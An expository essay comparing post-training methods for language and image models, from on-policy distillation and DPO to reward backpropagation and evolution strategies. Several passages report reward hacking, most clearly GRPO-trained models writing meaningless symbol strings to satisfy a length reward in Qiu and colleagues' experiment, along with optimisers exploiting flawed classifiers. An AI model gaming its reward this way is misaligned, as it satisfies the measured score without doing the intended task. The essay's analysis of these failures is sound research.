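A teacher can also grade text that the student wrote, a method called on-policy distillation. At each position in the student's response, the teacher supplies its own next-token probabilities for the same preceding text. *Escaping the KL Agreement Trap in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) attributes the method's efficiency to supervision that both covers every token, unlike a reward for the final outcome, and applies to situations the student actually reaches, unlike training on a fixed set of examples.

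The usual loss is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the student gives token $k$ probability $p_k$ and the teacher gives it $q_k$, the loss at one position is

$$D = \sum_k p_k \log \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

The loss $D$ is zero only when the student's distribution $p$ matches the teacher's distribution $q$. Gradient descent changes logit $k$ in proportion to $p_k\big(D - \log(p_k/q_k)\big)$. In the three-answer example, if the teacher's probabilities are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8, the loss is about 1.29 and the update to the student's logits is $(-0.46, 0.12, 0.34)$ times the step size. Computing this update requires the teacher's probability for every answer, including those the student didn't choose.

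The forward KL divergence swaps $p$ and $q$ in the formula. Its update is the teacher's probabilities minus the student's, $(-0.6, -0.1, 0.7)$, which is the cross-entropy update with the teacher's distribution in place of the one-hot vector. *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision* (2026) explains that forward KL encourages the student to cover everything that is likely under the teacher, while reverse KL discourages tokens that are unlikely under the teacher.

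In practice, most implementations use less of the teacher's information. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes versions that compare all the tokens in the vocabulary, only the most likely few, or only the token that the student sampled, and reports that the last has been the most common. *Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) describes a recipe from the company Thinking Machines Lab that treats the difference between the two log-probabilities of the sampled token as its advantage:

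$$\hat{A}_t = \log q(y_t) - \log p(y_t)$$

The software then passes this number to a standard RL loss. In the example, the possible updates are as follows.

| Sampled answer | Student's probability | Advantage | Update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −1.95 | (−0.58, 0.39, 0.19) |
| B | 0.2 | −0.69 | (0.49, −0.55, 0.07) |
| C | 0.1 | 2.08 | (−1.46, −0.42, 1.87) |
| Weighted average | | | (−0.46, 0.12, 0.34) |

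The average equals the full-vocabulary update at this position. The full version computes this gradient exactly, while the sampled version estimates it with REINFORCE, as *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* (2026) also shows. So on-policy distillation can go in either cell of the table's top row, depending on how much of the teacher's output the update uses.

The sampled version still gets a value for each token, whereas RL with a checker usually gets one value for the entire response. The sampled log-ratio $\log p(y_t) - \log q(y_t)$ equals the loss on average, but differentiating it directly gives only the student's score vector, because the teacher's term does not depend on the student's parameters. Score vectors average to zero, so the student would learn nothing from the teacher. The code must instead treat the log-ratio as a fixed number and multiply the score vector by it.

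Half the square of the log-ratio works as a loss because its derivative is the log-ratio times the score vector. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) finds that, with this loss, tokens to which the student gave low probability account for a disproportionate share of the updates. This is because the absolute values of a score vector's entries add up to $2(1-p)$, which is larger for less likely tokens. In the table, the sum is 0.6 for A and 1.8 for C, so C produces a much larger update even though its advantage is only slightly larger in size.

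Both versions usually omit part of the gradient for the whole response. An early token changes the text that all later predictions depend on, but according to *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026), the software holds the student's preceding text fixed during each update. Each token therefore gets credit only for its own agreement with the teacher, not for its effect on later agreement.

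The teacher can be the same model as the student rather than a larger one. *Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) describes self-distillation in which the teacher also sees a reference solution. In *SRPO* (Liu, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the model reviews its own attempt after learning the outcome and writes a short note on what went wrong. The same model, with this note added to its prompt, then scores the student's tokens. This can turn an outcome reward into a value for every token. With Qwen3-8B, the paper reports 73.3% on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition and success with about 3.8 times less computation than GRPO.

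Liu and colleagues call this reward "unhackable" because a low divergence always means that the teacher assigns a high probability to the student's text. This guarantees that the student agrees with the teacher, but not that its answer is correct. The teacher may evaluate text poorly when it would never have written that text itself, and *Your Teacher Can't Help You Here* argues that the teacher's supervision gets worse over the course of a student's response.

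### Recorded outputs that receive only a value

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on recorded pairs of responses, one of which a judge preferred. It replaces the RL stage of RLHF, and its derivation starts from the same objective, a high reward with a penalty for drifting from a reference model. For a penalty of strength $\beta$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

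Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \big(\pi^*(y \mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$ plus a constant for each prompt. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the difference between two rewards, so the constant cancels. As *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) explains, learning from preferences then becomes maximum likelihood with a logistic loss on pairs:

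$$L = -\log \sigma(m), \qquad m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

Here $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$. Training requires no separate reward model, and backpropagation can differentiate the loss directly.

The DPO update is the score vector of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, with the difference multiplied by $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$. In Wang and colleagues' geometric description, SFT moves in the average direction of the demonstrations, while DPO moves from the rejected response towards the preferred one.

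Suppose a judge prefers C to A in the three-answer example, the model still equals the reference model, and $\beta = 0.1$. Then $\sigma(-m)$ is one half and the update is

$$0.05 \times \big[(-0.7, -0.2, 0.9) - (0.3, -0.2, -0.1)\big] = (-0.05, 0, 0.05)$$

B's logit does not change, because nobody compared B with another response. The cross-entropy update for C would have lowered B's logit by 0.2. DPO's loss is differentiable, but its feedback is evaluative because it ranks two recorded responses without showing whether a third would be better than either.

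DPO also constrains the model less than SFT does, because its loss depends only on how the ratio between the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses has changed. If both probabilities fall by half, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability goes to responses that nobody judged. The loss can fall while the preferred response becomes less likely, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls by a larger factor. An on-policy method would eventually sample some of the unjudged responses and have them scored, but DPO trains only on the recorded pairs.

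Rewards can also determine how much weight a demonstration gets in training. Lv and colleagues list two methods, SRFT and LUFFY, that compute a GRPO-style advantage for a demonstration within a group that also includes the model's own rollouts. If every response in the group is correct, the demonstration's advantage is zero, whereas SFT would still train on it with a weight of 1.

Some methods combine cells within a single run. Hybrid Post-Training, from Lv and colleagues, chooses between SFT and RL based on the accuracy of the model's rollouts. They report a 7-point gain over their strongest baseline on AIME 2024 with Qwen2.5-Math-7B. *Alignment-Aware Model Adaptation via Feedback-Guided Optimization* (2026) adds a black-box verifier's score to a differentiable task loss and uses that score to weight the two for each input.

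### Backpropagating through a reward model

In RLHF, the expected reward is differentiable, but gradients can't be backpropagated through sampled tokens. Papers often say, less precisely, that RLHF needs RL because its objective is not differentiable. *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) gives this reason for using PPO or REINFORCE.

Standard RLHF treats the reward model as a black box and does not use its derivatives, although developers can inspect and differentiate the network. The PPO pseudocode in *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025) takes one score from the reward model for each finished rollout. According to *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026), the reward model "serves as the environment" for training the policy.

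In *GRADE*, Nel (2026) tried to use those derivatives. The method samples tokens with Gumbel-softmax, gives the reward model the resulting token mixtures, and backpropagates from the reward to the language model's parameters. A second version, GRADE-STE, uses the straight-through estimator so that the reward model receives real tokens.

Nel trained Qwen3-4B for 250 steps with each method to continue the openings of film reviews in a positive tone, using up to 64 new tokens. A sentiment classifier built on the same model supplied the reward.

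| Method | Reward on test prompts | Standard deviation of the gradient |
|---|---|---|
| GRADE | 0.590 | 68.44 |
| GRADE-STE | 0.763 | 0.003 |
| REINFORCE | 0.617 | 0.050 |
| PPO | 0.510 | not reported |

The result shows that reward gradients can train a language model on a short, simple task, but it is much weaker evidence that they are better than RL. The test reward is the same score that training maximised, measured on new prompts, so a higher score could come from better reviews or from text that exploits the classifier. GRADE-STE also moved much further from the original model than REINFORCE did under the same penalty, which makes over-optimisation a real possibility. The experiment did not include a comparison with GRPO.

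The gradient had a small standard deviation, but it may still have been inaccurate because the straight-through estimator is biased. Nel's schedule was meant to reduce the bias by lowering the temperature from 2.0 to 0.5 over 2,000 steps, but after 250 steps the temperature was still about 1.82. Nel also sketches a proof that Gumbel-softmax gradients vary no more than REINFORCE's under mild conditions. This is hard to reconcile with the plain version's gradients, which exploded during training.

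The method also needs a reward model that shares the policy's vocabulary and accepts mixtures of tokens. Nel notes that this rules out arbitrary external rewards. Even a compatible reward model may give unreliable gradients, since it was trained only on real tokens. *Entropy Aware Reward Guidance for Diffusion Language Model Alignment* (2026) makes this point about language models that fill in masked positions. The more evenly a mixture spreads over different tokens, the further it is from any of the reward model's training inputs, and the less reliable the gradient becomes.

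That paper uses the reward's gradient to steer individual outputs, without changing the model's parameters. *Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (2026) does the same, using the gradient to choose tokens to insert where the model is uncertain. A poor gradient does less lasting damage here because it affects only one response.

### Image diffusion, where both updates are available

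A diffusion model starts with random noise and removes a little of it at each of many steps, 50 in Clark and colleagues' experiments, until an image remains. Pixels are continuous, so small changes in the parameters change the image smoothly, and the reward's gradient can be backpropagated through the image to the parameters, which discrete tokens prevent. The same reward can therefore train the same generator either through backpropagation or through a gradient estimated from reward scores alone.

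DDPO (Black and colleagues, 2023) uses the score-function gradient. It treats noise removal as a sequence of random choices whose probabilities can be computed, and multiplies the choices' score vectors by the reward of the finished image. As Clark and colleagues acknowledge, DDPO can therefore use any black-box reward.

Clark and colleagues' method, DRaFT, differentiates the reward with respect to the image and carries the derivative back through the steps that produced it. They compared DRaFT with DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using 45 prompts that each named a common animal. The reward was a classifier's rating of each image's aesthetic quality from 1 to 10. DDPO reached 7.4 after 50,000 reward queries, and DRaFT maximised the score more than 200 times faster.

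The DDPO figures come from a paper on a competing method, though Clark and colleagues got them from DDPO's developers because the originally published results came from a faulty implementation. The size of the gap is still plausible, given how much information each method gets from an image. A 512 by 512 colour image has 786,432 numbers, and one backward pass gives the slope of the reward with respect to each of them, while DDPO gets a single number per image.

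Backpropagating through only the last $K$ steps worked better than backpropagating through all 50, which could make the gradients explode, as in the long chains that Metz and colleagues studied. Using only the last step ($K=1$) was the most efficient use of computation, but it ignores the parameters' effect on the first 49 steps, so its gradient of the expected reward is not exact. Another version adds fresh noise to the finished image and averages the last-step gradient over the resulting copies. With two copies, it was about twice as efficient as using the last step alone and needed about 10% more computation.

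Faster optimisation also exploits the flaws in a reward sooner. Clark and colleagues observed that the methods improved the images at first but eventually produced very similar, high-scoring ones. Following the gradient raises the classifier's score, whether the image becomes more beautiful or the classifier overrates it.

In *Exploring the Design Space of Reward Backpropagation for Flow Matching*, Wang, Niu and colleagues find the approach sample-efficient for flow-matching models, a newer, related family of image generators. But they report that memory and unstable gradients remain obstacles: with large models, there isn't enough memory to store the intermediate results of every step, and the gradient grows as it passes back to the early steps.

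### Learned critics and world models

If a reward has no usable gradient, a developer can train a network to predict the reward and use the gradient of the prediction. The survey *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025) describes LaSRO, which does this for images. It learns a differentiable substitute for the reward in the compressed space where the diffusion model works.

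Reinforcement learning has long used learned predictors of this kind, called critics, such as the value network in PPO. This network is differentiable with respect to its input, but PPO uses only its predictions, as a baseline, so PPO remains a score-function method.

A controller with continuous actions can use a critic's slope instead. Let $Q(s,a)$ predict the total future reward of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and let the policy compute the action as $a = \mu_\theta(s)$. The chain rule gives the update

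$$\nabla_\theta\, Q(s, \mu_\theta(s)) = \nabla_\theta\, \mu_\theta(s)\;\nabla_a Q(s,a)$$

If the action is the angle of a robot's joint, the critic shows whether a slightly larger angle should help, even if the robot has tried only one angle in that state. A world model extends this idea from the reward to the environment's behaviour by predicting the next state from the current state and action. Backpropagation can then carry a derivative through several predicted steps.

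These are the slopes of the estimate, which can closely match the true reward's values without matching its slopes. Suppose the true reward is $-x^2$ and the learned estimate is $-x^2 + 0.01\sin(100x)$. The estimate is always within 0.01 of the true reward. But at $x \approx 0.314$, where the two values agree exactly, the true slope is $-0.63$ and the estimated slope is $+0.37$, so an update that follows the estimated slope moves $x$ in the wrong direction. A score-function update that used the estimated values would be nearly unaffected by the sine term, provided its samples spread over a range much wider than the term's period.

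Real networks may be smoother than this example, but a policy trained to maximise an estimate also tends to favour actions for which the estimate is too high. New data from the real environment can correct such errors. In RLHF, the reward model is a learned estimate of human judgement, so even an exact gradient through it is only the gradient of predicted human judgement.

### Reinforcement pretraining

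Conversely, reinforcement pretraining turns a differentiable loss into a reward. The model reads a passage from a corpus, writes its reasoning, and guesses the next token. It receives a reward of 1 if the guess matches the text. The corpus contains the correct token, but when the guess is wrong, the update uses only the fact that it was wrong.

A reward can train the reasoning step, for which the corpus has no target. Without that step, replacing the differentiable loss with a reward would be a poor choice. The method takes a lot of computation. With eight rollouts of 100 tokens at each position, the model must generate 800,000 tokens for a 1,000-token page, while ordinary pretraining processes the page once.

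The reward can also be the log-probability that the model gives to the true next token after its reasoning. The usual derivation of REINFORCE no longer covers the whole gradient, because it assumes, as *REAL* (2026) points out, that the reward does not depend on the policy's parameters. If $z$ is the reasoning and $c$ is the true token, the gradient has two terms:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x,z)\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x,z)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(z \mid x)\big] + \mathbb{E}_z\big[\nabla_\theta\log \pi_\theta(c \mid x,z)\big]$$

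The first term is a score-function gradient, which uses only the value of the reward to make helpful reasoning more likely. The second is the ordinary cross-entropy update, which differentiates the loss to make the true token more likely after whatever reasoning the model wrote. Suppose the model chooses equally often between two lines of reasoning, which give the true token probabilities of 0.5 and 0.1. With the average reward as a baseline, their advantages are about $+0.8$ and $-0.8$, so the first line becomes more likely. The second term raises the probability of the true token after both lines.

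*Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026) applies rewards to longer stretches of real text. The model writes several continuations of a passage, and a second network converts each one, along with the true continuation, into a list of numbers called features. If $\phi$ denotes these features, $y$ the true continuation and $\hat{y}$ a sampled one, the loss is

$$\big\lVert\,\mathbb{E}[\phi(\hat{y})] - \phi(y)\,\big\rVert^2$$

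Differentiating the objective gives a policy gradient. The reward for a continuation rises when its features align with those of the true text and falls when they align with the average features of the model's continuations. The true text is available and the features are differentiable, but REINFORCE uses both only to compute a reward for each continuation.

*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a different method with a similar name, "pre-train space" RL. It samples and grades answers to mathematics questions but removes the question when it computes the score vector. The update therefore changes the probability of the answer as stand-alone text. With Qwen3-4B, the method performed about as well as standard RL for about 150 steps and then collapsed.

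Tan and colleagues traced the collapse to the correct rollouts. Training only on those made the model worse, while lowering the probability of the wrong ones improved it quickly, until its answers became too long. They then used the wrong rollouts in a first phase before switching to standard RL. This method averaged 57.54 over six benchmarks, a small gain over Dr. GRPO (57.04) and a larger one over GRPO (55.79).

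### Values used without their slopes

"Black box" describes how an update uses a reward, not a fixed property of the environment. DDPO and DRaFT can use the same aesthetic classifier, and PPO and GRADE can use the same kind of reward model, but only DRaFT and GRADE use the reward's gradient. The handbook *Generative Diffusion Modeling* (2024) classifies reward fine-tuning methods for image models by whether they use the reward model's gradient.

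Developers can have good reasons not to use a gradient that is available. *Soft Tokens, Hard Truths* uses RL to train chains of continuous tokens, though backpropagation through every step could in principle train them too. The paper notes that an earlier system, Coconut, does backpropagate this way, and that doing so requires a lot of computation.

Replacing a black-box reward with a differentiable loss is harder. Training a model by differentiating through unit tests, for example, would require a differentiable substitute for the tests, and the model would learn to satisfy the substitute instead.

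## Evolution strategies, where the network is a black box too

REINFORCE and its descendants treat the reward as a black box but still backpropagate through the network. Evolution strategies (ES) differentiates neither the reward nor the network. It adds random noise to the parameters, scores each perturbed copy of the model, and moves the parameters towards the noise that scored well. The method is decades old, and *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (Salimans, Ho and colleagues, 2017) revived it for neural networks that control simulated robots and play video games.

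### Noise in the parameters

Let $F(\theta)$ be the score of a model with parameters $\theta$, such as the share of a batch of questions that it answers correctly. The software draws a vector $\epsilon$ that contains one independent number per parameter, each from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The perturbed model has parameters $\tilde\theta = \theta + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\sigma$ sets the size of the noise. ES maximises the average score of such models:

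$$J_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_\epsilon\big[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\big]$$

Now treat $\tilde\theta$ as the sampled output. It has a Gaussian distribution around $\theta$, with log-density $-\lVert\tilde\theta - \theta\rVert^2/(2\sigma^2)$ plus a constant. The gradient of this with respect to $\theta$ is $(\tilde\theta - \theta)/\sigma^2$, which equals $\epsilon/\sigma$. The log-derivative identity behind REINFORCE then gives

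$$\nabla_\theta J_\sigma = \mathbb{E}\left[F(\theta + \sigma\epsilon)\,\frac{\epsilon}{\sigma}\right] \approx \frac{1}{N\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{N} F_i\,\epsilon_i$$

where $F_i$ is the score of perturbed copy $i$. This is the score-function gradient again, with the randomness in the parameters instead of the outputs. OpenAI's *Evolution strategies as a scalable alternative to reinforcement learning* (2017), a post about the same work, describes ES as REINFORCE for an agent whose action is to emit an entire parameter vector.

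A baseline is allowed for the same reason as before, because the noise averages to zero. Suppose a model has two parameters and three perturbed copies:

| Copy | Noise $\epsilon$ | Score | Score minus mean | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, −1.2) | 0.30 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 2 | (−0.8, 0.4) | 0.20 | −0.10 | (0.08, −0.04) |
| 3 | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.40 | 0.10 | (0.11, 0.09) |
| Sum | | | | (0.19, 0.05) |

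Both parameters rise, the first more than the second.

REINFORCE relies on a new random choice at each token, whereas in ES a single draw of noise affects every token a perturbed model writes. ES can therefore use greedy decoding, where the model always writes its most probable token, so all the variation between copies comes from their parameters.

### How far this resembles biological evolution

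Salimans and colleagues introduce ES in biological terms. Parameter vectors are "genotypes", the noise is mutation, the score is fitness, and the best vectors recombine to form the next generation. In the version they use, however, every copy starts from a single parent, and the software deletes all the copies after scoring them, including the best one. The next parent is the old one plus a weighted average of all the noise.

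The copies have no offspring, so there are no lineages, and they don't exchange parts of their parameters the way sexually reproducing organisms exchange genes. A poor copy also influences how the parent changes, instead of just dying out. In the table, copy 2 scored below average, so the parent moved opposite to that copy's noise.

Despite its name, ES "has very little to do with biological evolution", OpenAI concludes, and is best understood as black-box optimisation. Some related algorithms are closer to biology. *ES Is More Than Just a Traditional Finite-Difference Approximator* (Lehman, Chen and colleagues, 2017) compares ES with a genetic algorithm that keeps the best 5% of 12,501 networks as parents for the next generation, so each network descends from a particular ancestor.

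### What each loss of access costs

Pretraining, REINFORCE and ES can be put in order by how much of the path from parameters to score the update differentiates.

| Method | Network | Loss or reward | What training must find by trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Differentiated | Differentiated | Nothing |
| REINFORCE, GRPO | Differentiated | Opaque | Which outputs earn a high reward |
| ES | Opaque | Opaque | Which parameter changes lead to a high reward |

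The order concerns what the update uses, so a developer could also apply ES to a differentiable loss and ignore its derivative.

With a black-box reward, training has no information about what reward a different output would have received. If the network is also a black box, as in evolution strategies (ES), training also has no information about how each parameter affects the output. REINFORCE and ES both sum $N$ vectors, each multiplied by an advantage, but REINFORCE uses score vectors computed by backpropagation, while ES uses vectors from a random number generator.

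A simple case shows how much this can cost. Suppose the score is linear near the current parameters, with gradient $v$. After subtracting the unperturbed model's score, one copy gives the estimate $(v\cdot\epsilon)\,\epsilon$, which averages $v$. With $d$ parameters and $N$ copies, its expected squared error is

$$\frac{d+1}{N}\,\lVert v\rVert^2$$

For 4 billion parameters and 30 copies, the squared error is about 130 million times the squared length of the gradient. If the score were differentiable, one backward pass would give $v$ exactly.

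In OpenAI's preliminary tests on recognising handwritten digits, ES was up to 1,000 times slower than backpropagation. The gap was much smaller in reinforcement learning, where policy-gradient methods also have to estimate the gradient by sampling. On simulated robot tasks, ES needed at most about ten times as much data as TRPO, a policy-gradient method. Salimans and colleagues also tested ES on 51 Atari games, using about the same amount of computation as the published results for A3C, another RL method. ES did better than A3C on 23 games and worse on 28.

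They also argue that the number of parameters can make a problem look harder than it is. Giving a linear model every input twice doubles the number of parameters but makes the problem no harder, and ES behaves exactly as before if the noise and the learning rate are halved. The difficulty depends more on the number of directions that affect the score than on the total number of parameters.

ES can have an advantage when episodes are long. The score vector of an episode is a sum over its actions, so the variance of the REINFORCE estimate grows almost in proportion to the number of actions. The variance of the noise vector in ES does not depend on episode length. ES also avoids the computation and memory of a backward pass, and it can train networks with parts that have no derivative. It is easy to spread over many machines, because they can regenerate each other's noise from shared random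 seeds and only have to exchange the total rewards of their episodes.

Like REINFORCE, evolution strategies learn nothing unless the attempts differ. In some Atari games, perturbed networks often kept choosing one action whatever was on the screen, until Salimans and colleagues changed the architecture to make the networks more sensitive to their input.

### Whether ES only estimates the same gradient

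One could reasonably object that ES is just an inefficient way to estimate an ordinary gradient. The textbook method, finite differences, changes a parameter slightly and measures the effect on the score. Salimans and colleagues themselves observe that ES can be seen as finite differences in random directions, especially when $\sigma$ is small.

Lehman and colleagues reply that ES has a different objective. Finite differences improve the score of one parameter vector, $F(\theta)$, while ES improves the average over a cloud of vectors around it, $J_\sigma(\theta)$. For a smooth score and small noise, the two are related by

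$$J_\sigma(\theta) \approx F(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{\partial^2 F}{\partial\theta_i^2}$$

The second derivatives are negative at a peak, and more negative at a sharper one, so averaging lowers the score more at sharper peaks. Suppose the score, as a function of one parameter, has a bell-shaped peak of height 1 and width 0.1, and another far away of height 0.6 and width 1. With $\sigma = 0.02$, the average score is 0.98 around the narrow peak and 0.60 around the wide one. With $\sigma = 0.2$, the averages are 0.45 and 0.59, so the lower peak now has the better objective value.

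Lehman and colleagues demonstrated the difference on artificial two-parameter landscapes. One was a hill with a hole of zero reward at the top. With $\sigma = 0.16$, ES settled in the middle of the hole, because most of the perturbed points around it landed on high ground. With $\sigma = 0.002$, it stopped at the edge, as finite differences did. On another landscape, ES with large noise crossed a flat gap to reach higher ground. When there was no reward beyond the gap, it did not cross, because none of its samples received a reward there. Large noise also made ES stop partway along a path that narrowed as the reward rose.

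The effect also appeared in networks of about 167,000 parameters that controlled a walking robot. Lehman and colleagues trained ten networks each with ES, the genetic algorithm and TRPO until the robot walked about equally well under all of them, then added noise to the parameters. The ES networks retained significantly more of their performance than the others.

The objection therefore holds for very small noise but not in general. The OpenAI post says that ES and RL have the same objective, the expected reward, but the accompanying paper defines two different averages, one over sampled actions and the other over perturbed parameters. The difference is especially clear with greedy decoding, where a tiny parameter change usually leaves the text unchanged. The score of a single model therefore has zero slope almost everywhere, while the average over perturbed models changes smoothly.

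### Fine-tuning language models with 30 copies

Before 2025, developers had used ES to train all the parameters of a model only when it had at most a few million, and many researchers expected the method to fail on larger models. In *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025) applied it to all the parameters of language models with up to 8 billion. They used a population of only 30 copies, while earlier work had used 10,000 or more for much smaller models.

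The algorithm is close to basic evolution strategies. The software stores only the random seed for each copy's noise, adds the noise to the model one layer at a time, scores the copy with greedy decoding, and then subtracts the same noise. It normalises the 30 scores as GRPO does within a group of rollouts. On the main task, the noise scale $\sigma$ was 0.001.

That task was Countdown, in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For instance, 100, 50, 6 and 3 make 950 as $100 \times (6+3) + 50$. Training used 200 problems and testing used 2,000. Every method was allowed the same number of scored responses. The 2025 version of the paper gives these accuracies, in per cent:

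| Model | Before training | PPO | GRPO, groups of 30 | ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 14.4 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.7 | 14.2 | 14.8 | 37.3 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 10.0 | 20.1 | 32.5 | 60.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 55.1 | 52.8 | 66.8 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 | 16.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3.2 | 35.3 | 38.8 | 51.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 42.8 | 51.3 | 61.2 |

Qiu and colleagues used the same settings for ES throughout but tuned the RL methods separately for each model, over a grid of four combinations. The 2026 version adds GRPO and Dr. GRPO runs with VERL, a widely used RL library, and reports that ES still improved every model the most.

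The advantage did not extend to harder mathematics. Qiu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with ES and describe the results as competitive with those of three published models trained by PPO, GRPO and Dr. GRPO. The comparison somewhat favors ES because they chose which ES checkpoints to report by their scores on the test benchmarks, a practice they call standard in the field. ES also raised a 14-billion-parameter model's accuracy on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract grid puzzles, from 0.2% to 29.5%, but they ran no RL method on those puzzles for comparison.

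Another experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B to give short answers. The reward was minus the difference in length between the response and the shortest correct answer, so a model could earn the full reward by writing nonsense of the right length. Models trained with GRPO sometimes wrote short strings of meaningless symbols when the penalty for drifting from the original model was zero or weak. A stronger penalty prevented this. ES had no such penalty, yet Qiu and colleagues observed no reward hacking in its runs.

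At its best setting, ES reached an average reward of 0.919 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a KL divergence of 0.81 from the original model. The best GRPO setting without hacking reached 0.911 with a divergence of 1.59. Rewards also varied less between ES runs, with a standard deviation of 0.008 compared with 0.038 for GRPO.

Qiu and colleagues suggest that ES resists hacking because it favours parameter vectors whose neighbours also score well, and the neighbours of a single hacked solution are unlikely to do so. They also point out that GRPO has more chances to find a hack because it samples each token at random. These explanations are plausible but untested, and the experiment is very small, with two training prompts, eight test prompts and four runs per setting. A hack that worked across a wide region of parameters would still score well on the smoothed objective.

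### Similar accuracy from very different parameter changes

In April 2026, Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, compared the parameters that ES and GRPO arrive at. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on 200 prompts for each of four tasks, with a population of 30 for ES and eight rollouts per prompt for GRPO. Neither method had a penalty for drift. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

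| Task | Before training | GRPO | ES, 100 steps | ES, 300 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 20.5 | 74.5 | 75.1 | 78.6 |
| Mathematics | 61.8 | 68.8 | 72.4 | 74.0 |
| Chemistry | 63.4 | 74.9 | 68.1 | 76.5 |
| Yes-or-no reading questions | 83.7 | 86.6 | 87.2 | 88.1 |

On Countdown, ES leads by at most 4 points, whereas in Qiu and colleagues' table it leads GRPO by up to 28. ES also uses more samples. At the reported settings, 100 steps of ES require 600,000 responses (30 copies answering 200 prompts at each step), while 20 passes of GRPO through the prompts require 32,000. The results therefore show that ES can reach similar accuracy, but they don't support the claim that it is more sample-efficient.

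ES and GRPO changed the parameters very differently. Hoy and colleagues measured the straight-line distance from the original model while training on the four tasks in sequence, with 100 ES steps for each. After the first task, ES had moved the parameters by 87.28 and GRPO by 1.00, in nearly orthogonal directions. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs (2026)* reports that ES drifted about 1,000 times as far as GRPO in the same number of steps.

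Nearly all of this distance can be explained as a random walk. Suppose that no parameter affects the score, so that the normalised scores are pure chance. Each step then adds independent noise with variance $\alpha^2/N$ to every parameter, where $\alpha$ is the step size. After $T$ steps, the expected squared distance is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert\theta_T - \theta_0\rVert^2 = \frac{\alpha^2\,T\,d}{N}$$

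With $\alpha = 0.00075$, $N = 30$ and about 4.02 billion parameters, the formula closely matches the measured distances:

| ES steps in total | Distance predicted by the random walk | Measured, ES | Measured, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 86.8 | 87.28 | 1.00 |
| 200 | 122.8 | 122.76 | 1.15 |
| 300 | 150.4 | 149.99 | 1.65 |
| 400 | 173.7 | 173.00 | 1.84 |

The reward does not appear in the formula, so a run with meaningless scores would be expected to travel about as far.

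ES can still learn because the noise is spread over billions of directions, while the useful movement accumulates in a few. In Hoy and colleagues' model of a linear score, the average movement along the gradient is at most $\alpha$ per step, or 0.075 after 100 steps. This is tiny compared with the total distance of 87, but the noise along the gradient is only about 0.002. Drift in the other directions does little harm because they hardly affect the task score.

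The same account explains the right angle, since a random direction in a space of billions of dimensions is almost perpendicular to any given direction. It also fits a test in which Hoy and colleagues mixed the parameters of the two trained models in different proportions. Accuracy changed smoothly from one model to the other, with no drop in between, as expected if most of the difference between the models had little effect on the tasks.

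Moving the original model along GRPO's direction raised accuracy within a very short distance, then lowered it soon after passing the trained model. Along the ES direction, accuracy rose gradually over a much longer distance. On general tests outside the training tasks, moving along the ES direction had much the same effect as moving in a random direction.

The evidence for the random walk is strong for this model, but the experiments tested no other model and used only one random seed. The account of learning is less certain, because it assumes a linear or quadratic score, and the close numerical match is for the distance travelled, not the rate of improvement. Qiu and colleagues independently found that most of the parameter changes in their Countdown models were almost indistinguishable in size from those of a random walk, even though accuracy had risen substantially.

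## The argument for sorting training by feedback rather than by analogy

Evolution strategies and GRPO change a model's parameters in very different ways, but neither learns anything from a question if every attempt earns the same score. Pretraining has no such limit. This suggests classifying training by the feedback it uses, whatever animal or species it happens to resemble. The argument has four premises:

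1. The right way to tell kinds of learning apart is by what an update can use about the consequences of an output.
2. Natural selection and reinforcement use only the consequences of variants that actually occurred.
3. RL fine-tuning uses only the consequences of outputs that the model actually tried.
4. Pretraining also corrects alternatives that the model never tried.

If all four are true, RL fine-tuning belongs with natural selection and reinforcement, and pretraining belongs with neither. No single label would then fit "gradient descent", because both kinds of training use it. (Premise 4 does not call the pretraining gradient pathwise, so the argument avoids that common mistake.)

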